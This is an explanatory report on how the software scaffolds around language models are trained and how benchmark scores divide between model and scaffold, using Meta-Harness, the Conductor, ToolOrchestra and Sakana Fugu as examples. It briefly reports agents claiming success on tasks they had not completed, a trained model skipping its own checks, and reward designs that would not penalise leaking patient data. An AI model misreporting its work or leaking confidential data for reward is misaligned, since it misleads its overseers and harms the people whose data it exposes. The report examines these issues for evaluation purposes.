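# What is being evaluated when the software around an AI model is itself trained

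## What is a scaffold, and what changes when it is trained?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Training sets its numerical parameters, called weights, which usually stay fixed after release. Most people use a model through a chatbot, a coding assistant or an automated research tool, which surrounds the model with more software. This software, called a scaffold or harness, supplies instructions, runs programs the model calls, stores notes and determines when the work is over.

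Engineers first wrote scaffolds by hand. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) traces the history from that work to methods that automatically tuned a single part, usually the prompt, and then to methods that revise the scaffold using test feedback without changing the model's weights. Sometimes the company that trains the scaffold did not make the model. The resulting product can pass or fail a test because of the model, the scaffold or only the combination of the two, and the score alone does not show which.

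### One task, with and without a scaffold

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains OpenAI's coding agent Codex using the example of a request to add an architecture diagram to a software project's README, the file that introduces the project.

Suppose the model receives only that sentence. Software converts it into tokens (the numbered chunks of text on which the network operates), the network produces more tokens, software converts those back into text, and the process ends. Because the model has no access to the project, it can return a generic diagram or ask what the project contains, but the README doesn't change until a person edits it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call like this as the limiting case of an agent, with one answer and no action on the outside world.

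With Codex around the model, the same request goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools (among them a shell, which runs commands on the computer), the folders in which commands may write, the rules for asking the user's permission, the current folder and, last, the user's sentence.
2. The model returns a request to run a command that prints the README.
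3. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. Further rounds can follow, in which the model requests other files or writes the diagram into the README.
5. The model returns an ordinary message with no tool request in it, such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The scaffold takes this as the signal to stop and hands control back to the user.

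In every round the network took in text and produced text, just as it did alone. The scaffold supplied the file, carried out the edit and ended the work. It also manages the length of the prompt, which grows with each round, because a model can handle only so many tokens at once. Past a certain threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated conversation with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction. From then on the model has only what the substitute kept of the earlier conversation.

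Other scaffolds contain more. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists memory that lasts across sessions, a verifier that checks whether the task was done, retry logic that can switch to a different model after repeated failures, safety limits, and ordinary code for steps too sensitive to leave to a model. A verifier is needed because agents sometimes report success when they have not completed the task. Safety limits can fail to cover some tools. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, an enclosed area of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own restrictions.

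### Model, scaffold, system

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled definitions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and stops it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs tests and grades them. For convenience, this report uses the broad sense, in which a scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model that determines what reaches it, which tools it can use, what is in memory and when the work stops.

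A model is the trained network with fixed weights. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that much of this literature does not clearly separate the model from the system. They propose that a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, together with the architecture needed to run them. This test includes a small trained adapter attached to the network but excludes a system prompt, a database from which the system retrieves documents, and the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

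The filters on their list, which screen inputs and outputs, are difficult to classify. A filter that consists of rules is not a model, but a trained one has parameters of its own and may count as one. The same reasoning applies to any trained network inside a scaffold. A trained scaffold, meaning one with at least one part that came from training or automatic search against a score, can therefore contain models. Sun and colleagues treat several trained parts as a single model only when the parts jointly produce one inference and cannot do so separately, so a network that assigns work and a network that receives it would normally count as two. "The model", without qualification, is best read as a role, that of the central network around which the rest operates.

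A system is a particular version of a model running in a particular version of a scaffold, with its tools, safeguards and budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that test reports specify a similar list: the model and its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness, the safeguards and, separately, the budget of tokens, attempts and time. The budget can affect results substantially. OpenAI cites cyberattack tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold larger token budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tried.

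### Every score has two arguments

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, use a notation that makes the dependence explicit. Let M be the model, H the scaffold and x a task from some collection of tasks 𝒳. Running the system on x produces a run τ, the full record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. The same system can behave differently on the same task twice, so τ is a draw from a probability distribution, written p_M(H, x). A reward function r(τ, x) grades the run. The score is the average grade:

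$$S(M,H)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\;\tau\sim p_M(H,x)}\big[r(\tau,x)\big]$$

The randomness is large enough to matter in practice. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

This formula has no S(M), a score for the model alone, because even a test of the "bare" model uses a prompt, some settings and a rule that stops after one answer, which together make a very thin H. Holding H fixed and swapping models compares the models under that scaffold, and their ranking may differ under another. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the scaffold around one fixed model produced a sixfold gap on the same benchmark. Dividing such a gap between the model and the scaffold is hard because a scaffold's effect varies with the model, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports from several studies.

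### Which parts can be learned

Almost every part of H can now be trained or searched over. *Co-Harness* (2026) divides the scaffold into five adjustable components: prompts, tool definitions, reusable skills, middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) and a policy for long-term memory. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) divides it into prompts, tool interfaces and control logic. Both lists cover text and code, but *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts model routing and the launching of subagents as part of the harness, and the learned part of these may be a neural network.

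| Part | What it determines | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and skills | The instructions and advice that reach the model | Text |
| Scaffold code | Retrieval, memory, tool interfaces, retries, stopping | A program |
| Router | Which model handles a request | A classifier or a set of thresholds |
| Controller | Which models or tools to call, and with what instructions | The weights of a network |
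| Search policy | How many candidate answers to generate, and which to keep | A scoring network or a selection rule |
| Filter | Which inputs and outputs to block | A classifier |

An engineer can inspect a rewritten prompt or program by reading it line by line and comparing it with last week's version. Retrained weights can't be read this way, so the engineer has to run the system to learn what changed.

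Controllers are already on the market. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of controllers trained to direct a pool of leading language models, though the customer sees what looks like one model. For each query, a Fugu model picks the worker models (those it calls to do part of the job), assigns their instructions or roles, and decides how to combine or check their outputs.

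### Three ways for a model and a scaffold to come together

In the oldest arrangement, people write the scaffold H by hand. Even then, they usually fit it to the network. For example, Codex's engineers include separate instruction files for particular models.

The second arrangement is automatic search around a frozen model. The developer keeps M fixed and searches for the H that maximizes S(M, H). In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a coding agent read the code, scores and logs of earlier candidates and wrote new ones, typically about 60 in a search. On a text-classification test with a fixed model, GPT-OSS-120B, the scaffold it found reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed scaffold. No weights changed, so the gain must lie in the scaffold or in its fit with that model. Some gains transfer to other models. A scaffold that the same method found for mathematics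 problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search.

Training the model and scaffold together is newer, and it makes the division between M and H much harder to defend. *HarnessX* (2026) argues for joint training because a scaffold with the right tools can gain nothing if the model is too weak to use them, and a model trained under a poor scaffold may acquire abilities that the scaffold never calls on. *Co-Harness* describes maximising S over M and H at once as impractical, partly because each change in the weights alters which changes to the scaffold are worth making. It instead alternates between improving the model and improving the scaffold, keeping the other fixed each time.

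*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of what training a model and its scaffold together produces. The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter model to repair software while another AI model rewrote its tools and "hooks", pieces of code that give the agent feedback as it works. Across three benchmarks, the untrained model solved 31.1% of tasks on average. Training the weights alone raised this to 35.3%, and the full method raised it to 44.9%. (The weights-only version had twice as many practice runs for updating its weights, though the full method also used computation on its AI teachers.) Removing the new tools and hooks while keeping the trained weights lowered performance by up to 7.7 points. The model also received written advice on repair strategy, but only during training. The gains from this advice persisted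 after it was removed, which means that part of the scaffold had ended up in the weights.

Some work also moved from the model to the scaffold. Later in training, the model ran fewer tests on its own repairs, although it had a testing tool and received reminders. The AI teacher responded by changing the tool that prepares a repair for submission so that it ran the related tests automatically. Someone who examined only the weights would find that the model tends to skip its checks, even though the system as a whole runs them. In the terms of *Work Agents* (2026), an ability can reside in the model's training, in retrieved context, in a reusable skill or in control code, and here testing moved from the model's training to control code.

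A model trained jointly with a scaffold therefore can't be treated as independent of that scaffold when it is tested elsewhere. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) argues that a model trained under one scaffold picks up preferences specific to it. A different interface can then change the model's choices even when the best choice is the same, and a more capable scaffold can make results worse until the model has adapted.

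### Why it matters that somebody trained it

Hand-written scaffolds also shape behaviour and have bugs, but training a scaffold adds an objective. Tang and colleagues kept a change to the tools only if it improved either the share of successful attempts or the share of attempts usable for further training, without lowering the other. The second share matters to the trainer but not to someone who later uses the agent. Neither share measures safety, except where a software test happens to catch the harm.

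A trained part also has its own training data, which can make it fail in new ways. A router trained on few difficult cases may send a difficult case to a weak model, even if a strong model would have handled it well. Reusing data can also inflate scores. According to *Harness-Delta Attribution*, some methods search for a scaffold on a benchmark's tasks and then report their final score on the same benchmark.

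The parts of a system can come from several developers. The system of Tang and colleagues combined a Qwen model, an existing scaffold called mini-swe-agent, advice written by a GLM model, and tools written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The parts can also change long after the model is tested. Bolin points out that an outside tool server can change the list of tools it offers in the middle of a conversation.

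### A hospital and three companies

In a hypothetical case that combines these pieces, Company A trains a language model, tests it and publishes a model card describing the model and its test results. Company B buys access to the model and trains a controller to direct it. Company C supplies a tool, a database of harmful drug interactions. A hospital buys B's product to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened and what to prescribe. The hospital adds its own template and connects the product to its patient records.

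A patient goes home after pneumonia with nine medicines. B's controller instructs A's model to extract the medicines from the record, sends the list to C's database, and passes the reply back to A's model with an instruction to write the letter. The model produces four drafts. A search policy, also trained by B, selects one. A filter then checks it for other patients' details, and a hospital doctor reads and signs it.

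M is A's model, and H is everything else: the controller, the search policy, the filter, C's database and the hospital's template. The task x is this patient's record with the request for a letter, and τ is the log of all the calls. B trained its controller with a reward r of 1 when a doctor signed the draft without editing it, and 0 otherwise. That is a sensible commercial target, but if warnings make letters longer and doctors tend to edit long letters, it also rewards the controller for consulting C's database less often.

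A's tests could not have covered any of this, since B's controller did not exist when A ran them. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing a medical documentation system with the tools and filters its users will have, and on summaries of real clinical work rather than multiple-choice questions. The hospital could commission such a test. But A's model card dates from March, C changed its database format in June, and B retrained the controller in July.

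## How is a scaffold trained around a model?

When Company B retrained the controller in the hospital's product, it had to decide which parts could change, which tasks to practise on and what to count as a success. Developers mostly take one of two approaches. Some search for better scaffold code without changing any network. Others train a small network, the controller, to direct larger ones. Either way, the main model's weights do not change, and they are often stored on the servers of a company that takes no part in the training. A few research groups also train a model and its scaffold together, which requires access to the model's weights.

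### Searching over scaffold code

The Meta-Harness search of Lee and colleagues leaves M frozen and looks for the scaffold H with the highest score S(M, H). In their experiments H is a single Python file that builds the prompts, retrieves examples and manages memory. Ordinary training nudges each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, but a line of code has no equivalent of a slight nudge. The method therefore has to write whole programs and try them out:

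1. The researchers supply a few working scaffolds. Software runs each one with M on a set of practice tasks, the search set, and saves the code, the scores and the full logs in a folder.
2. A coding agent, the proposer, goes through the folders with ordinary file-search commands, looking for the causes of earlier failures.
3. The proposer writes new scaffolds, on average two or three per round.
4. Software discards any that lack the required interface and runs the rest with M on the search set.
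5. The new code, scores and logs go into new folders, and the next round begins.

A typical search produces about 60 candidates over 20 rounds. The researchers then test the best candidates on tasks whose results the proposer was never given. If they care about both accuracy and prompt length, they keep every candidate unless another one is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

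The proposer was Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote scaffolds for models from other companies. Its weights did not change either, so anything the search "learned" was stored in the folders. The experiments suggest that the logs matter most. Lee and colleagues compared proposers with different amounts of information on text classification. The best scaffold scored 41.3% on the search set when the proposer had only earlier code and scores, 38.7% when it also had written summaries of the runs, and 56.7% when it had access to the raw logs.

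In another of their searches, on command-line tasks, two early candidates each combined a structural repair with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than their predecessors. Using the logs, the proposer inferred that the shared prompt change was to blame, which it could not have done from the two scores alone. It then tested the structural repairs separately. After further setbacks, it switched to a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold, and this became the best candidate of the run.

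#### What the search found

In the text-classification experiment, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B received labelled examples one at a time, while the scaffold managed what to remember, and then labelled new cases. The search chose its scaffold from 40 candidates. That scaffold beat ACE, a hand-designed scaffold that curates a running set of notes, by 7.7 points.

That margin is an average over three tests. On predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, the new scaffold raised accuracy from 29% to 45%, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the net gain. It also did better at matching symptoms to diseases (86.8% against 77.8%) but slightly worse at predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction (14% against 16%). On nine further datasets that played no part in the search, its advantage was smaller, with an average of 73.1% against 70.2% for ACE. The new scaffold also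 added fewer tokens to the prompt, about 11,400 compared with 50,800 for ACE.

For mathematics, the search produced 109 candidate scaffolds over 40 rounds. Each was a way of finding useful worked examples among at least 500,000 solved problems and showing them to the model. The chosen scaffold raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, compared with no retrieval. The researchers had used one of the five, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the scaffold, so only the other four were new to it. Without GPT-OSS-20B, the average gain is about 5.1 points.

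The more serious qualification is that a standard keyword search, with no automatic design, already gained 3.4 points, which leaves 1.3 for the search over code. The benefit also varied considerably between models. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.4-nano gained 8.7 points and GPT-5.4-mini only 1.6, although OpenAI makes both.

The third experiment used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a scaffold and to report their final results. With Claude Opus 4.6, their scaffold completed 76.4% of the tasks, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built scaffold from which the search started. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next-best reported agent.

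They defend the choice by saying that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams also tune their scaffolds on it. They also read the code and searched it for strings taken from particular tasks. These checks can uncover a memorised answer, but they are much less likely to uncover a general procedure that happens to suit these 89 tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how the scaffold would do on other tasks.

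In all three experiments, the search optimised success on the task, and in text classification it also considered prompt length. The search produced a Python file and did not change any model's weights. Anthropic and Google kept their models' weights to themselves, as OpenAI did for its closed models.

Lee and colleagues keep the program that writes scaffolds separate from the scaffold under test, but one program can also be both. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code, producing a growing tree of modified versions. Such methods usually build on the versions that score highest on software-engineering tests, on the assumption that a good programmer will also be good at improving itself. Wang and colleagues find that an agent's current score can be a poor predictor of its potential for further self-improvement, so a search that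 extends only the top scorers may abandon a version that would have led to the best scaffold.

### Training a controller

A code search produces a fixed program, while a controller generates part of the scaffold afresh for each request. The controller is a neural network, so developers can train it with reinforcement learning, in which it makes attempts, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the better ones.

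The two controllers below, the Conductor and ToolOrchestra's Orchestrator-8B, both use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each practice task the controller makes a group of attempts. The algorithm then measures each attempt τ against the rest of its group:

$$A(\tau)=\frac{R(\tau)-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

R is the reward and A is the "advantage". Training raises the probability of the choices in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. The workers' answers affect R, but the update changes only the controller, so a company can train a controller around GPT-5 or Claude with just a paid account and no access to their weights.

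#### The Conductor

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, most of them at Sakana AI, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to direct other models. They started from the openly available Qwen2.5-7B. The trained controller directed models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller ones with open weights.

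The Conductor writes a complete plan of up to five steps before any worker starts. After some reasoning in text, it outputs three lists of equal length: the subtasks in plain English, the ID number of the worker for each subtask, and the earlier results each worker may read. For example, for a programming problem about counting certain sections of an array, the Conductor assigned worker 2 to devise an efficient algorithm, then assigned worker 0 to implement it in Python with access to worker 2's reply. The last worker's output goes to the user as the answer.

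The reward has three levels:

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if software cannot read the three lists}\\ 0.5 & \text{if the plan runs but the final answer is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\end{cases}$$

The middle reward level, 0.5, trains the model to write plans in the required format. Once every plan in a group is readable, the subtraction and division in GRPO make rewards of 0.5 and 1 equivalent to 0 and 1, so only correctness affects the training signal. The reward formula has no term for safety or cost. If a worker refuses a subtask and that makes the final answer wrong, the plan earns 0.5, the same as if an arithmetic error had made it wrong.

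The training data comprised 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Nielsen and colleagues ran 200 updates on two graphics processors, with four problems per update and 64 plans per problem. Most of the computation happened elsewhere, in calls to worker models. The run produced 51,200 plans, which would have required around 150,000 calls if each plan had three steps, the average for the finished controller.

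Early in training, the Conductor issued sensible subtasks but rarely had work checked. By the end, it was assigning planners, asking workers to share their reasoning and adding verification steps. A three-billion-parameter version chose the same workers in the same proportions but scored lower on programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger Conductor's better-written instructions. Training therefore taught the Conductor more than which models are good at which tasks.

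On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the Conductor scored 93.3% when its workers could reason at length, and GPT-5 alone scored 90.8%. When each worker was limited to short answers and its lowest reasoning setting, as in training, the Conductor scored 66.7% and the best single workers scored 46.7%. The Conductor's lead was 20 points with these limits and 2.5 points without them. Its score therefore depends on the settings of the models it calls.

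#### ToolOrchestra

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter controller, Orchestrator-8B, from the open model Qwen3-8B. At each turn, the controller reasons in text, calls one tool with chosen parameters and reads the result, rather than planning everything in advance. It can take up to 50 turns. The tools include web search, a search of local documents, a Python interpreter and other language models, all in the same format. Each of these worker models comes with a description, which another language model wrote after examining the worker's attempts at ten training tasks. Developers can therefore give the controller a new worker by adding a paragraph of text.

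Its reward is more elaborate than the Conductor's. For each run τ, software records a list V of quantities: how often the controller called each tool, whether the run solved the task, the cost in money (with a minus sign) and the time taken (also with a minus sign). It rescales each quantity to lie between 0 and 1 within the group of attempts. A second list, P, holds weights between 0 and 1 for how much the user cares about each item. The reward is

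$$R(\tau)=\begin{cases}V_{\text{rescaled}}(\tau)\cdot P & \text{if the run solves the task}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up.

Suppose a user gives success a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0. Run A solves the task for 10 cents, run B solves it for 30 cents, and run C fails after spending 5 cents. On the rescaled cost measure, where the cheapest run gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0. The rewards are then 1.4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, because a failed run gets no credit for its low cost. The group mean is 0.8, so training strongly favours the choices made in run A, mildly favours those in B and discourages those in C.

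This formula has no safety term either. The closest thing is the tool preference, and Su and colleagues mention users who prefer local search for privacy. The weights on calls can't be negative, though, so a user can reward the controller for searching locally but can't directly penalise it for sending a confidential query to the web. If the controller had leaked a patient's name to an outside service in run A, its reward would still have been 1.4.

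The practice tasks came from GeneralThought-430K, an existing collection of reasoning problems, and ToolScale, a synthetic set that the researchers made for this training. For ToolScale, a language model invented databases and tools in ten domains, wrote user requests, and supplied the correct sequence of tool calls for each. Software removed tasks whose supplied solution produced an error, tasks that no model solved in eight attempts, and tasks that needed no action. A run succeeded if it left the database in the correct state, touched the right entries, and mentioned the required information. These checks catch one kind of harm, an unwanted change to a record, but only inside the simulated database. For questions with a short answer, GPT-5 judged whether the answer was right, so it was both a worker and a grader.

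Su and colleagues tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many disciplines), FRAMES (factual reasoning) and τ²-Bench (conversations in which an agent must call the correct functions). Their comparisons make it possible to follow one small network through successive changes to its surroundings:

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost (US cents) |
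|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 3.2 | 24.2 | not possible | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B, same tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, most of the improvement came before any training, from letting the small model call larger ones. Training added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. The saving is arguably more impressive than the gain in score, since the margins over GPT-5 are only two to three points. The margin on τ²-Bench is also uncertain, because Su and colleagues could not fully reproduce the 84.2% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.

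Giving a model access to more tools and other models does not always improve its performance. GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1% to 21.2% when it had the full set of tools and models but no special training. It delegated most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B, with the same setup, relied heavily on GPT-5.

Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices during training so that the controller would not come to depend on one set. They then swapped in worker models it had never called. Orchestrator-8B still beat the other controllers they tried, but its scores fell to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, even though its weights had not changed. Even if NVIDIA published an accurate score for Orchestrator-8B, that score could be off by 30 points for a customer with different workers.

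### Fugu, a controller sold as a model

Unlike the Conductor and ToolOrchestra, which were research projects, Fugu is a commercial product. *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI's launch announcement of June 2026, describes the product's pool of worker models as entirely swappable. If a supplier withdraws a model, Fugu is supposed to use others instead, and the company intends to add new models as they appear. Sakana AI presents this as protection against export controls and dependence on a single vendor. It also means that the workers can change while the customer's own code stays the same.

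There are two versions, which work differently. The one called simply Fugu chooses a single worker for each input. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report*, it consists of a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state into one number per worker. The preferred worker is the one with the highest number. Fugu does this without generating any text, so it is fast but, unlike the Conductor, leaves no written plan.

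Sakana AI trained this version in two stages. In the first, it ran every worker several times on a large collection of problems with known answers. If worker j earned an average reward of r̄ᵢⱼ on problem i, the target probability for choosing it was

$$p_i(j)=\frac{\exp(\bar r_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(\bar r_{ik}/T)}$$

The setting T controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. If three workers have average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and T is 0.1, the targets are about 73%, 27% and almost zero. The controller learns from these targets that the top two workers are nearly interchangeable here, which it would not learn from a label identifying only the best one. Training adjusted only the extra layer and some scaling factors inside the language model.

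However, a model that answers isolated questions well may still work poorly in a long session. Some models plan well but handle files and tools unreliably, while others reason less well but work more reliably. For the second stage, Sakana AI therefore built tasks from real sessions in coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. It used an evolutionary method, which makes many slightly altered copies of the controller, runs each on whole tasks and blends the most successful copies into the starting point for the next round. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

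Fugu-Ultra, the slower and more expensive version, is based directly on the Conductor. It writes plans of up to five steps and is trained with the same reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. The main additions concern memory. Within a plan, each worker sees only the earlier results that the controller allows it to see, because otherwise the first worker's approach tends to steer later workers. Across plans in the same conversation, workers share a record of earlier tool use. In Fugu, as in the research systems it is based on, the training reward covers task success and (for Ultra) the format of the plan, with no term for safety.

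#### Fugu's scores and those of its workers

At launch the pool included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Sakana AI published these scores, in percent, for the three workers and its two products:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
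| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| τ³ Banking (customer dialogue) | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
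| Long Context Reasoning | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCRv2 (retrieval from long texts) | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Fugu-Ultra beats all three workers on seven of the eleven tests, ties on one and trails at least one of them on three. Its lead ranges from 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam to 4.7 on LiveCodeBench. Plain Fugu also beats all three on seven tests, but on SWE-Bench Pro it scores 59.0%, about ten points below Claude Opus 4.8. It seems that a one-line rule sending every request to Claude would have done much better on that test than the trained controller.

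However, Sakana AI used the scores reported by the workers' developers wherever it could, while it ran Fugu in deliberately simple scaffolds, such as mini-swe-agent for software repair. Claude's reported score may come from a scaffold that suits it better. The ten-point gap could therefore be due to Fugu choosing workers badly, the simpler scaffold, or both. The same uncertainty applies where Fugu leads.

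In a better-controlled comparison, agents repeatedly modified the training program of a small language model to lower its error. All four systems used the same scaffold and the same computing budget per experiment. Averaged over three attempts, Fugu-Ultra reached an error of 0.9774 and the best single model reached 0.9781. The difference of 0.0007 is smaller than the standard deviation between attempts for either system (0.0019 and 0.0011), so it seems premature to conclude that orchestration performs better. The gap was larger in a second test, where the systems had to write a program to recover the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered over the page. On 25 pages, Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 out of 1 and the best single model scored 0.642.

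One Terminal Bench run shows how a team of models can beat its members. Fugu-Ultra had GPT-5.5 set up a server for software packages, and GPT-5.5 reported that the server was reachable. Fugu-Ultra then assigned Claude Opus 4.8 to list everything that could be wrong. Claude found that the successful check had come from a leftover process, not the new server. With that information, GPT-5.5 completed the job. Sakana AI did not have either worker's weights, and those weights had not changed. It contributed the controller, which assigned one company's model to review the work of another's.

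### Changing the weights and the scaffold together

Every method so far takes the worker models as given. Lee and colleagues name the obvious next step, which is to let the scaffold and the model's weights develop together. If θ stands for the model's weights, one round of the alternation in *Co-Harness* looks like this:

$$\theta_{t+1}\approx\arg\max_{\theta}\,S(M_{\theta},H_t),\qquad H_{t+1}\approx\arg\max_{H}\,S(M_{\theta_{t+1}},H)$$

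Here "arg max" means the choice with the highest score. Each step only involves a problem that developers already know how to handle.

Alternation has a weakness, however, which some invented success rates for a coding agent make plain:

| | Scaffold without a testing tool | Scaffold with a testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely tests its work | 40% | 38% |
| Model that habitually tests its work | 39% | 55% |

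Suppose training starts in the top left corner. Adding the tool alone lowers the success rate slightly, because its description takes up space in the prompt and the model doesn't use the tool. Teaching the habit alone also lowers it slightly, because the model wastes effort on tests that it can't run properly. A procedure that changes one part at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at 40% and never reach the 55%. Tang and colleagues' rule for accepting new tools partly avoids this problem. It also counted attempts usable for training, so a tool that didn't raise the success rate could be kept until the weights had been trained to use it.

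The researchers could train their Qwen model because they had a copy of its weights. They did not train GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewrote the tools. A developer can also train the model that edits the scaffold to make better revisions.

The Conductor has an extension of roughly this kind. Nielsen and colleagues gave the controller its earlier plan and the result, and let it either accept the answer or write a new plan. It learned to do this in 20 further training updates on 350 problems. GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on BigCodeBench, a programming test. In response, the controller shifted work to Claude and Gemini, and its score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. The option to revise made no difference on AIME 2025.

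In this version, the Conductor can name itself as a worker, and Sakana AI says that Fugu can also call copies of itself. The same weights are then used both to write the plan and to carry out part of it, so updating the controller also updates one of its workers. An evaluator who wanted to test a new controller with the same worker would have to keep an old copy of the network to use as that worker.

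Companies that make both a model and a coding tool are in the best position to train the two together. Sakana AI could use sessions from other firms' tools only to teach its controller which worker to pick. The maker of a worker can run the training tasks inside its own tool and adjust the worker's weights. A customer who buys that model separately and runs it in a different scaffold still gets weights shaped by training in the maker's tool.

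In the hospital example, Company B cannot do this with Company A's model, which it can only call. It could replace that model with one whose weights are public and train it together with the controller. B would then hold the weights of both, and the published tests of the original model would no longer describe the network writing the hospital's letters.

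## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of every run:

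| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard scaffold | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
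| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

All twelve runs used the same network. Its best score was 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, where the run also cost 28% less. Raising reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard scaffold but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, where there was hardly any room left to improve. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two may be chance, but the gap between the scaffolds is large at every setting.

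Both scaffolds are thin. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward whatever notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing context. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it compacts long conversations, as Codex does. A programmer can turn on both features in the settings of OpenAI's programming interface (API), without training a scaffold.

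### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

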